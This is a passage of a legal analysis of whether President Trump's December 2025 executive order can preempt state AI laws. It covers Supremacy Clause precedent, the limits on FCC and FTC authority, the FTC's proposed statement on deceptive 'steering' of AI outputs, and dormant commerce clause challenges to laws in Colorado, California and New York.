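# Can Trump's executive order preempt state AI laws? The constitutional and legal analysis

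## What the order says and why it cannot displace state law by itself

Executive Order 14365, which President Donald Trump signed on 11 December 2025, does not preempt any state law on artificial intelligence (AI), and does not purport to. Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law. The order instructs federal officials to sue states over their AI laws, list the most burdensome ones, look for grant money that the government could withhold from states that keep them, and explore whether existing agencies can override state AI laws. Some of these steps could lead to preemption later, if a court, Congress or an agency with the necessary power supplies the legal force.

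The order is part of a dispute over who should regulate AI in the United States. Congress has not enacted a comprehensive AI statute, and states have passed their own laws on deceptive practices, discrimination, child safety and transparency. The administration objects that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups. Defenders of the state laws reply that in American regulation, states usually act first and Congress later decides whether the country needs a single rule. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* gives consumer protection, environmental regulation and financial services as earlier examples.

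The executive order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws", Bullock (2025) writes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI. Bullock was correcting headlines from December 2025 that suggested Trump had immediately eliminated those laws.

### The text of the order

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as published in the Federal Register, has nine sections and just under 1,400 words. In section 1, Trump says that the country is in "a race with adversaries" and that state laws form a patchwork, embed "ideological bias" in AI models and sometimes regulate beyond state borders. The operative provisions come after section 2, which declares in one sentence a policy of sustaining American AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework".

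- Section 3: the Attorney General must set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the sole job of challenging state AI laws inconsistent with the section 2 policy. The suggested grounds are that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are unlawful for some other reason.
- Section 4: the Secretary of Commerce must publish an evaluation within 90 days that identifies "onerous" state AI laws. It must cover at least those that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and those that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.
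- Section 5: Commerce must declare states with onerous laws ineligible for part of the money in BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal broadband program, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants.
- Section 6: the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must open a proceeding to consider a single national standard for what companies report and disclose about their AI models. The standard would override state laws that conflict with it.
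- Section 7: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
- Section 8: two White House advisers must draft a recommendation for a federal statute that preempts conflicting state laws. The draft must spare lawful state rules on child safety, on data center infrastructure and on a state's own purchase and use of AI.

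Bullock points out that the exception for child safety applies only to section 8. Nothing in section 3 stops the Task Force from suing over a child safety law.

The order assigns all of these duties to federal officials. No provision requires a state to stop enforcing a statute or allows an AI company to ignore one. Trump acknowledges in section 1 that a national standard does not yet exist and that the administration "must act with the Congress" to get one.

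Section 9(b) then requires officials to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", a clause that presidents put in most executive orders. In practice, it limits each official to the powers that Congress has granted, so an agency that could not preempt state law before the order still could not after it. The clause does not make every instruction lawful. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that similar wording did not save Trump's 2017 order against "sanctuary" cities, because a general saving clause could not override the order's specific commands.

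### What can override a state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes three things "the supreme Law of the Land": the Constitution, the laws of the United States made in pursuance of it, and treaties. State judges must follow these even when state law conflicts with them.

A federal statute can preempt state law expressly, as the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 does by barring states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Preemption is implied when a company cannot obey both the federal and the state rule, or when the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. Courts also infer preemption when federal law leaves no room for state rules in a field, as they have held for the registration of foreign nationals. Regulations can also preempt state law if the agency issues them within powers delegated by Congress.

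Only the Constitution, a federal statute, a treaty or a valid rule made under one of them can override state law. An executive order can therefore override state law only if it draws on one of those sources. This order draws on none that displaces state AI laws, so it is only an instruction to officials.

*Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) supports the opening premise. Kansas had convicted three men of identity theft for using other people's Social Security numbers on tax withholding forms when they took jobs. The men argued that federal immigration law left such matters to federal prosecutors. The Supreme Court disagreed, and Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers". The case concerned criminal enforcement, but the reasoning extends easily to AI. A President's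 wish for light regulation is also a preference of a federal officer, even if it is published in the Federal Register.

The leading case on what a President can do by order is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to avert a strike. The Court held 6–3 that the seizure was unlawful. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that presidential power must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. Justice Robert Jackson wrote a concurrence that later courts have treated as the working test. It holds that the President's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain in a "zone of twilight" when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

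*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) applied the principle from *Youngstown*, a case about private property, to state law, on facts much closer to a dispute over the AI order. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican national, to death without telling him of his right under a treaty to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States owed Medellín and 50 other Mexicans a new review of their cases. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum declaring that state courts would give effect to the ruling. Texas's highest criminal court refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal. The Court held that the treaties did not operate as domestic law without legislation, and that the President could not give them that force by memorandum.

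Bush had a better claim than Trump, whose order rests on no treaty. The United States was under an international obligation, and the Court called the interests behind Bush's memorandum "plainly compelling".

Some executive orders do override state law. In *Letter Carriers v. Austin* (1974), the Court let an order on labor relations in the federal workforce prevail over state libel law. That order governed the President's own employees, and Congress had authorized Presidents to regulate their conduct. Trump's order opens by generally invoking "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". It cites particular statutes only for the evaluation by Commerce, the broadband conditions and the FTC's policy statement. Whether the FCC and FTC have any power to preempt state law depends on the communications and consumer protection statutes, which the order cannot change.

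The order also imposes no duty on AI developers and grants them no right, so a company that complies with state law does not violate it. A court looking for a conflict would be comparing a state statute with a statement of policy. The Harvard Law Review essay reaches the same result from the separation of powers, arguing that agencies may interpret statutes and choose how to enforce them but cannot preempt state law without a statute behind them.

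### The foreign-affairs argument

One Supreme Court decision came close to letting presidential policy displace a state statute by itself. In 1999 California passed a law to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs collect unpaid insurance claims. It required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. President Bill Clinton meanwhile reached an agreement with Germany on a compensation foundation, and his administration favored voluntary settlement through an international commission. The agreement contained no preemption clause, but five justices held in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) that California's law was preempted because it interfered with the President's conduct of foreign policy.

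A government lawyer could argue from *Garamendi*, where the majority found preemption in a policy that no statute contained. Trump frames AI as a contest with foreign adversaries, and the United States would rely on the leading developers that states regulate to win it. The lawyer would argue that if California could not obstruct Clinton's approach to Germany, it should not be able to slow Trump's AI race with China.

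The analogy fails mainly because Clinton's policy took the form of agreements with foreign governments, while Trump's order is not an agreement with anyone. Presidents had used such agreements to settle claims against other countries for about two centuries, and Congress had acquiesced. The subject matter also differs. California's earlier law concerned business done in Europe half a century before, a matter governments were already negotiating, whereas its AI statutes deal with risks to the public and products offered to Californians.

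*Medellín* further limited this argument. Chief Justice John Roberts described *Garamendi* and the cases before it as covering a narrow set of circumstances, in which executive agreements settled civil claims with foreign governments or nationals. The Court declined to extend those cases to Bush's memorandum, even though it carried out an international judgment. International rivalry is a much weaker connection to foreign affairs than that judgment was. If rivalry were enough, a President could suspend state labor, tax and environmental law for any industry that competes abroad. Truman could not seize steel mills even during a war. The argument would be stronger if a state law obstructed the terms of a binding international agreement on AI.

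### The laws at issue

The order names only one state's law. It is Colorado's, and the statute that Trump criticized never took effect.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Developers of these systems and businesses that deployed them had to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A company that followed the act's detailed requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care. For deployers, those requirements included a risk management program, impact assessments at least once a year, notices to consumers, and a chance for consumers to correct wrong data after an adverse decision.

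The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people on the basis of age, race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. Trump's order quotes this phrase without the word "unlawful" and warns that the act may force models to produce false results. On a natural reading, "unlawful" limits the definition to disparities that discrimination law already forbids.

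Colorado postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026. After industry criticism and a challenge in federal court, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes the new law both as a substantial revision and as a repeal and reenactment, while Morrison Foerster (2026), another firm, calls it a repeal and replacement. The opening instruction of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is to "repeal and reenact, with amendments" the whole of the part that the 2024 act had added to the state code. The bill therefore replaces the old text with a new one on the same subject, effective 1 January 2027.

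The new version drops the duty that Trump objected to. Companies no longer have an affirmative obligation to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The remaining duties mostly concern disclosure. Developers must document their systems for the businesses that deploy them. Those businesses must tell consumers when an automated system will materially influence an important decision, and explain its role within 30 days if the outcome is adverse. The consumer can then ask for corrections and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", for human review. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and only the state attorney general can enforce the new duties.

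California's two laws are also about disclosure. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, calls it the nation's first frontier AI safety legislation. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The act also requires developers to issue transparency reports on new models and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it protects whistleblowers. A leaked draft of Trump's order criticized SB 53 by name. The signed version does not mention it, and Bullock took this to lower the odds of federal action against the law from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

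AB 2013, in force since the same day, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data online. The legislature wanted consumers to be able to compare systems, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). The law exempts systems for security, aircraft operation and national defense.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

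### What Congress has done

Congress could preempt all these laws under its power over interstate commerce. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill. Polis supported the idea, according to the privacy group EPIC, while 40 state attorneys general opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July 2025.

Jackson's test gives that vote some legal weight. Several justices ruled against Truman partly because Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power in 1947. States can similarly argue that Trump is seeking by executive order what the Senate refused five months earlier. The argument has limits, since the senators struck one provision from a budget bill and enacted no rule of their own. Still, the vote makes it very hard to claim that Congress has silently approved preemption by the executive.

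The administration went back to Congress in March 2026 with the legislative framework that section 8 of the order called for. It recommended preempting state AI laws that impose undue burdens, while letting states keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection.

Members of Congress produced more detailed texts. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years in return for new federal rules. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the freeze would cover laws related to AI development. That wording seems to cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act more clearly than Colorado's new statute, which mostly governs businesses that use AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections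 for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page Great American AI Act would also require audits of leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected the bill within hours.

A tougher proposal emerged in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. This bill, too, would override state AI laws.

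Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. Any bill pending when the session ends in January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will control what replaces it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard could follow. That standard would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

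## Whether the FCC or FTC can preempt state AI laws

Until Congress passes a new statute, the administration has to find the power to preempt state AI laws in existing ones. Trump turned to the FCC, which administers the Communications Act of 1934, and the FTC, which enforces the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914. Neither act mentions AI or gives its agency a general power to override state law.

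An agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it. The Supreme Court applied that rule to the FCC in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The FCC had tried to dictate how states depreciated telephone equipment when setting local rates, because it thought their methods would frustrate federal policy. The Court ruled for the states because the Communications Act left local rates to them. Justice William Brennan wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act", let alone preempt a state's laws, until Congress confers that power.

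### How courts test an agency's claim to power

Under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), courts for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court extended this deference to an agency's view of its own jurisdiction in *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013). It overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. An AI rule could not survive merely because the FCC's or FTC's reading of the statute was plausible.

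Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act to set limits that would shift electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court held that the phrase was too vague to support such a change. It noted that the agency had found this power in a rarely used provision, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program. States could likewise point out that the FCC and FTC would be relying on general language written long before AI existed, and that the Senate voted down a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

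The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, did not change the major questions doctrine. The Court held 6–3 that a 1977 emergency powers statute does not let the President impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the doctrine, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of the opinion. The other three justices in the majority reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. The ruling still helps the states because six justices refused to find a vast power in general words. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also rejected an exception for foreign affairs, which weakens any argument for relaxing the doctrine because of competition with China.

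An agency could avoid the major questions doctrine by claiming only narrow authority. A rule on how telephone companies disclose their use of AI in customer service would hardly raise a major question, but it would also leave California's and Colorado's statutes in force.

### The FCC and the Communications Act

The Communications Act gives the FCC authority over communication by wire and radio and the companies that provide it, including broadcasters, telephone companies, and cable and satellite services. An AI developer trains software and sells access to it over the internet, using the network much as a bank or a newspaper does. The state laws that an FCC disclosure standard would displace have little to do with transmission. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only in-house, and AB 2013 requires them to describe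 their training data.

The FCC's clearest preemptive power is in section 253 of the act, which bars state laws that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service, or have that effect, and directs the FCC to preempt them. The agency was exploring this route before Trump signed the order. It had opened an inquiry into state and local barriers to building wireline networks, in which it also asked about state AI laws. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Communications Commission opened consultation in inquiry on provisions concerning preemption* dates the comment period from 17 November to 17 December 2025.

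The trade association INCOMPAS and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the inquiry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*. Twenty-three attorneys general, led by Colorado's Philip Weiser, opposed preemption. They listed state laws on matters such as AI-assisted rent setting, new consumer scams and opting out of automated decisions. They argued that none of these was "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks", in a filing described in Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption Rule*. EPIC (2026) and two other advocacy groups likewise told the FCC that Congress had given it no jurisdiction to preempt state AI regulation.

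The attorneys general are right about almost every law in dispute. A duty to publish a safety framework, for example, does not keep anyone from offering telephone service. But Section 253 might apply if a state required human approval each time a carrier's software rerouted traffic, because that could stop the carrier from running its network.

The FCC's best argument for a general standard on AI models would start from the act's definition of an "information service", which includes offering a capability for generating or processing information "via telecommunications". A chatbot that answers questions over the internet fits that definition quite well. The FCC already requires broadband providers to disclose how they manage their networks. It based a version of that rule on section 257 of the act, which concerns barriers to small businesses entering the telecommunications and information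 services markets. The FCC could adopt a similar rule for AI companies and argue that it preempts conflicting state rules.

Congress gave the FCC detailed powers over telecommunications services but very few over information services, which limits its power to preempt state laws. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed the FCC's repeal of its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing traffic. The FCC had reclassified broadband as an information service to repeal the rules, and had also barred states from adopting such rules themselves. The court upheld most of the repeal but struck down the blanket ban on state rules, holding that where the FCC lacks authority to regulate, it "equally lacks the power to preempt state law".

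The classification that best fits a chatbot therefore leaves the FCC with the least power over it. Section 257 does not add to that power, because it directed the FCC to remove entry barriers using powers found elsewhere in the act. The court in *Mozilla* upheld the broadband disclosure rule, but that rule covered companies that connect customers to the network, and courts still deferred to agencies under *Chevron* at the time.

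Another argument is that the federal policy of leaving information services unregulated preempts state law even without an FCC rule. The Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, accepted this reasoning in *Charter Advanced Services v. Lange* (2018), holding that Minnesota could not regulate an internet telephone service. If that reasoning covered chatbots, it would threaten state rules for nearly every online business. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Gorsuch, doubted that such a policy counts as "law" under the Supremacy Clause. The argument also fits poorly with Trump's order, which asks the FCC to consider regulating AI disclosures.

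FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the day after Trump signed the order that the agency would start the proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*), but the order's 90-day deadline does not start until Commerce publishes its evaluation of state laws. There was still no sign of the proceeding on 29 November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) listed the main attempts to override state AI laws: the order itself, the White House's legislative framework and a proposed FTC statement.

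### The FTC's proposed statement

On 1 July 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which appeared in the Federal Register six days later at 91 Fed. Reg. 41,638. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that this was almost four months after the order's deadline. By then, Colorado had already replaced the law that Trump complained about.

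The FTC relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It first argues that AI companies have represented to users, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim for the "best output possible given technological and resource constraints". It quotes marketing lines such as "Like an expert in your pocket" and cites a report that, more than 90% of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. It concludes that users have no reason to expect a hidden agenda.

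"Steering" means designing a system to pursue an undisclosed objective that its users did not request and would not expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) gives the FTC's example of a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices". The FTC regards such steering as likely deceptive, whatever the motive. It does not treat hallucinations, which are false answers caused by a model's technical limits, as deceptive in themselves.

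The FTC says that wanting to comply with state law does not excuse deception. It concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law. But in a passage quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*, it argues that any state law that "requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers" would conflict with section 5, and that federal law would override the state law to the extent of the conflict. Its main example is Colorado, where it says even the revised act could make AI companies liable for discrimination caused by their customers' use of a product, which might push developers to alter outputs.

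The claim about expectations is the weakest part of the argument. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) makes the most detailed case against it. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to January 2021, agrees that secret steering can deceive people. But much of the marketing is what the FTC has traditionally called puffery, meaning vague boasts that reasonable buyers do not take literally. The 90% figure suggests that people rely on AI answers, but it is weak evidence of what they think developers train the systems to do.

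In a passage quoted in IAPP's *A View from DC*, the FTC also concedes that users may expect a chatbot to balance "succinctness, clarity, relevance, accuracy and other objectives". If users expect a mix of aims, the FTC needs some way to tell which undisclosed aims mislead them. It admits in its statement that this line "may be difficult to draw".

### A lending model under the deception test

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices.

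Suppose a developer sells banks a model that predicts which applicants will repay a loan. Tests show that it rejects creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from other groups, largely because it relies on postal codes. The developer fears liability for discrimination and retrains the model without postal codes.

Whether this misleads anyone depends on what the developer told the banks. If it promised the most accurate predictions possible, and retraining made them noticeably worse, then failing to tell the banks about the change could mislead them. If it advertised a model tested for compliance with lending law, the banks received what was advertised. The retrained model might not be less accurate, because postal codes may have been a poor substitute for information about income and debts. *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination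 Laws*, from the consumer law group NCLC, disputes the FTC's assumption that removing bias reduces accuracy.

The reasonable-consumer part of the test is harder for the FTC to meet. A bank expects a credit model to comply with discrimination law because the bank faces liability too. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) similarly argues that people who apply for credit, housing or jobs expect the company to follow the law and not discriminate. The FTC's theory is more plausible for a chatbot that answers a factual question, because users have less reason to expect an adjusted answer.

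Materiality would be easiest to prove if the retraining caused a large loss of accuracy, since banks lose money on bad predictions. Sayyed points out that the FTC's 1983 policy calls for special caution before finding an implied claim material.

The FTC could win a deception case against a developer, including one that makes hiring tools, that promised accuracy and hid a real loss of it. But the deception would be in making the promise and hiding the loss, and Colorado law doesn't require developers to do either.

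### Whether a company can obey both laws

The developer in this example can satisfy section 5 and keep the change it made for Colorado by clearly telling the banks that it removed postal codes to reduce the risk of discrimination. The FTC mostly agrees. Its summary, *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), says a company can avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims, if it makes clear that it is prioritizing objectives users would not expect. The disclosure must also be prominent and persistent, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

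Under *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a company cannot claim that complying with both state and federal law is impossible if federal law lets it do what the state requires without first getting permission. Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug, and she won damages in Vermont because the label did not warn strongly enough about the method of injection. The manufacturer argued that it could not comply with both Vermont law and the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had approved the label. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because federal rules allowed the company to strengthen the warning on its own. An AI company can likewise add a disclosure without anyone's permission.

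The FTC could instead argue that state law obstructs the purpose of section 5 even if a company can comply with both. Arnold & Porter suggest that laws like Colorado's could do this by pushing developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully, which makes undisclosed distortion more likely. The best precedent is *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit demanding airbags would obstruct a federal regulation that deliberately let carmakers choose among different restraints. The FTC has no comparable regulation for AI, and section 5 does not set out a balance between accuracy and fairness that a state could upset.

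The FTC cites only one case for preemption, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), and it has the same problem. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups that filed joint comments, note that the Court in *Schneidewind* relied on comprehensive federal control over interstate gas pipelines. Section 5, by contrast, is a general ban on unfair and deceptive conduct, and states have long enforced their own consumer laws alongside it. Sayyed adds that the burden of making a disclosure is not enough to create an obstacle.

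Colorado's revised act is an especially poor target for preemption because it mostly requires companies to provide documents and notices. The digital rights groups also dispute the FTC's account of the act's liability provision, which allocates fault in lawsuits under existing discrimination law and limits a developer's liability to uses the developer intended, advertised, documented, configured or contracted for. The obstacle argument would be much stronger against a state that ordered companies to alter outputs and forbade them to tell users.

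### Why a policy statement lacks the force of law

In a policy statement, an agency explains how it reads the law and intends to enforce it. The FTC Act distinguishes these statements from rules that define particular practices as unlawful, which require a longer procedure that includes informal hearings. To act on its theory, the FTC would have to bring a case against a company and persuade a court that section 5 supports that theory. The threat of an investigation might still lead a company to change its product, but the state law would remain in force.

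Even the FTC's opinion on preemption might carry little weight in court. In *Wyeth*, the FDA had declared in the preamble to a regulation that lawsuits like Levine's interfered with its work. The Supreme Court gave that view no deference, partly because the FDA had reversed its earlier position without letting states comment. The FTC has invited comments, but its consistency is more doubtful. EPIC notes that in 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of harming customers, especially women and people of color, with a facial recognition system whose accuracy the company had failed to test. The FTC then treated a failure to guard against biased errors as a violation of section 5.

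Critics disagree on whether a formal rule would fix the problem. Sayyed describes rulemaking as the lawful way for an agency to create binding obligations that preempt state law. The digital rights groups think a rule would fail too, because Congress never clearly authorized national standards for AI outputs, as the major questions doctrine would require. A rule about disclosing a model's design objectives would be fairly close to the FTC's ordinary work on deception, but the FTC would be claiming much broader authority if it set the correct level of accuracy and displaced state discrimination law.

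Precedent also weighs against using an FTC rule to invalidate state statutes directly. In *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), the D.C. Circuit struck down an FTC rule that declared certain state restrictions on optometrists unfair. The court held that the FTC Act does not give the agency authority over a state acting as a sovereign.

### The First Amendment objection

The FTC's theory also raises a free speech problem, because deciding whether a model has distorted an answer can mean deciding what the right answer is. The digital rights groups compare this role to a federal agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a prominent warning about their ideology. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about what to display as protected expression. The groups argue that decisions about training a model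 deserve similar protection.

Groups that usually favor light regulation share the concern. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Public Comment re Federal Trade Commission Request Public Comment Its Policy* objects that the FTC would be deciding which views are truthful. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) is more sympathetic to the FTC's aims. It agrees that a patchwork of state laws is harmful, since companies generally cannot build fifty versions of a model, but it says Congress should set the national framework and warns against using section 5 for "algorithmic speech-policing".

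The FTC would probably reply, as Arnold & Porter expect, that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That argument is strong when a company makes a specific false claim about its product, but weaker when the FTC infers a promise of objectivity from a slogan and then judges answers about history or politics against it. The FTC's examples also weaken its argument. Sayyed observes that they concern aims such as "equity" and avoiding disparate impact, while a footnote exempts some safety refusals and cybersecurity limits that may frustrate a user's request just as much. A court could take that pattern as evidence that the FTC is targeting a viewpoint. In *Moody*, however, the Court did not decide whether the First Amendment protects the output of AI models.

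The comment period closed on 31 July 2026. Four months later, Broadband Breakfast was still describing the FTC's statement as proposed.

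## Challenging state AI laws in court

Even where no federal statute or agency rule preempts a state AI law, the administration can argue that the law violates the Constitution. The first ground Trump's order suggests to the Task Force is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, and the Justice Department memo that created the Task Force in January 2026 repeats it.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant commerce clause. A challenger can use it to argue that a state law favors local companies, regulates conduct in other states, or places a burden on interstate commerce that clearly exceeds the law's local benefits.

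### Laws that favor local companies

Courts are strictest with state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses. In *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), the Supreme Court struck down rules in Michigan and New York that let in-state wineries ship directly to consumers but prohibited or restricted direct shipping by out-of-state wineries. A state can save such a law only by showing that it could not achieve a legitimate purpose without discriminating.

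Bullock gives the example of an AI law that places heavy requirements on out-of-state developers and exempts local ones to give them an advantage. If New York demanded safety audits from every developer except those based in New York, a court would almost certainly strike the law down, because building a model in New York doesn't make it safer.

The AI laws in dispute do nothing like this. SB 53's heaviest duties apply to companies above a revenue threshold, many of which are Californian. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the most detailed commerce clause case against state AI laws, but it concedes that few recent proposals explicitly discriminate. Its case depends on the other two arguments.

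### From cantaloupes to pork

The balancing test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Bruce Church grew cantaloupes in Arizona and trucked them about 30 miles to California for packing. Arizona ordered the company to pack them in Arizona, so that the boxes would identify the state and its growers would get credit for good fruit. Complying would have required a new packing plant costing about $200,000. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Arizona. It held that an even-handed law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Bullock points out that the Court distinguished Arizona's interest in its growers' reputation from safety, where it had long accepted local regulation.

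*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) tested how far that rule limits a state law with large effects in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, and nearly all of it comes from other states. Two farm groups sued, though they admitted that the law treated all producers alike. They argued that courts should strike down almost any state law whose practical effect is to control commerce outside the state, and that this law failed *Pike* balancing. The justices divided differently on each question.

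| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is a state law almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere? | None | All nine |
| Had the producers alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Barrett, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
| Could a court weigh that burden against the law's benefits? | Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
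| Should the Court uphold the dismissal of the case? | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson |

California won 5–4 because Barrett, who thought the burden was substantial, did not think judges could weigh farmers' costs against the moral value of treating pigs better. The four dissenters would have returned the case to the lower court to apply *Pike*. Perault and Ramaswamy write, incorrectly, that the dissenters would have invalidated the law.

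Six justices kept the balancing test, and five accepted that the cost of changing production nationwide could be a substantial burden. An AI developer might therefore get past the first step of a *Pike* claim, but it would still have to show that the burden clearly exceeded the law's benefits.

The argument about out-of-state conduct also survives in a narrow form. Gorsuch distinguished the pork law from one that directly regulates transactions in other states between people with no connection to the regulating state. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law that controlled what drug manufacturers could charge wholesalers in other states if the drugs eventually reached Minnesotans. American Innovators Network's *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech*, which presents the start-up lobby's view, uses that decision to show that *Ross* did not end such claims.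 But most AI laws look more like California's pork law, which set conditions for sales in California, than the Minnesota law, which set the terms of sales made elsewhere.

### The argument from Andreessen Horowitz

Perault and Ramaswamy say that states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud, and leave the national market for AI models to Congress. They object to laws that make developers write safety protocols, test for risks and publish the results. They expect these requirements to do little for safety and even to harm it, by drawing engineers away from routine problems that affect more people. They expect small companies to suffer most, citing a study that found Europe's privacy law cut small companies' profits by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%.

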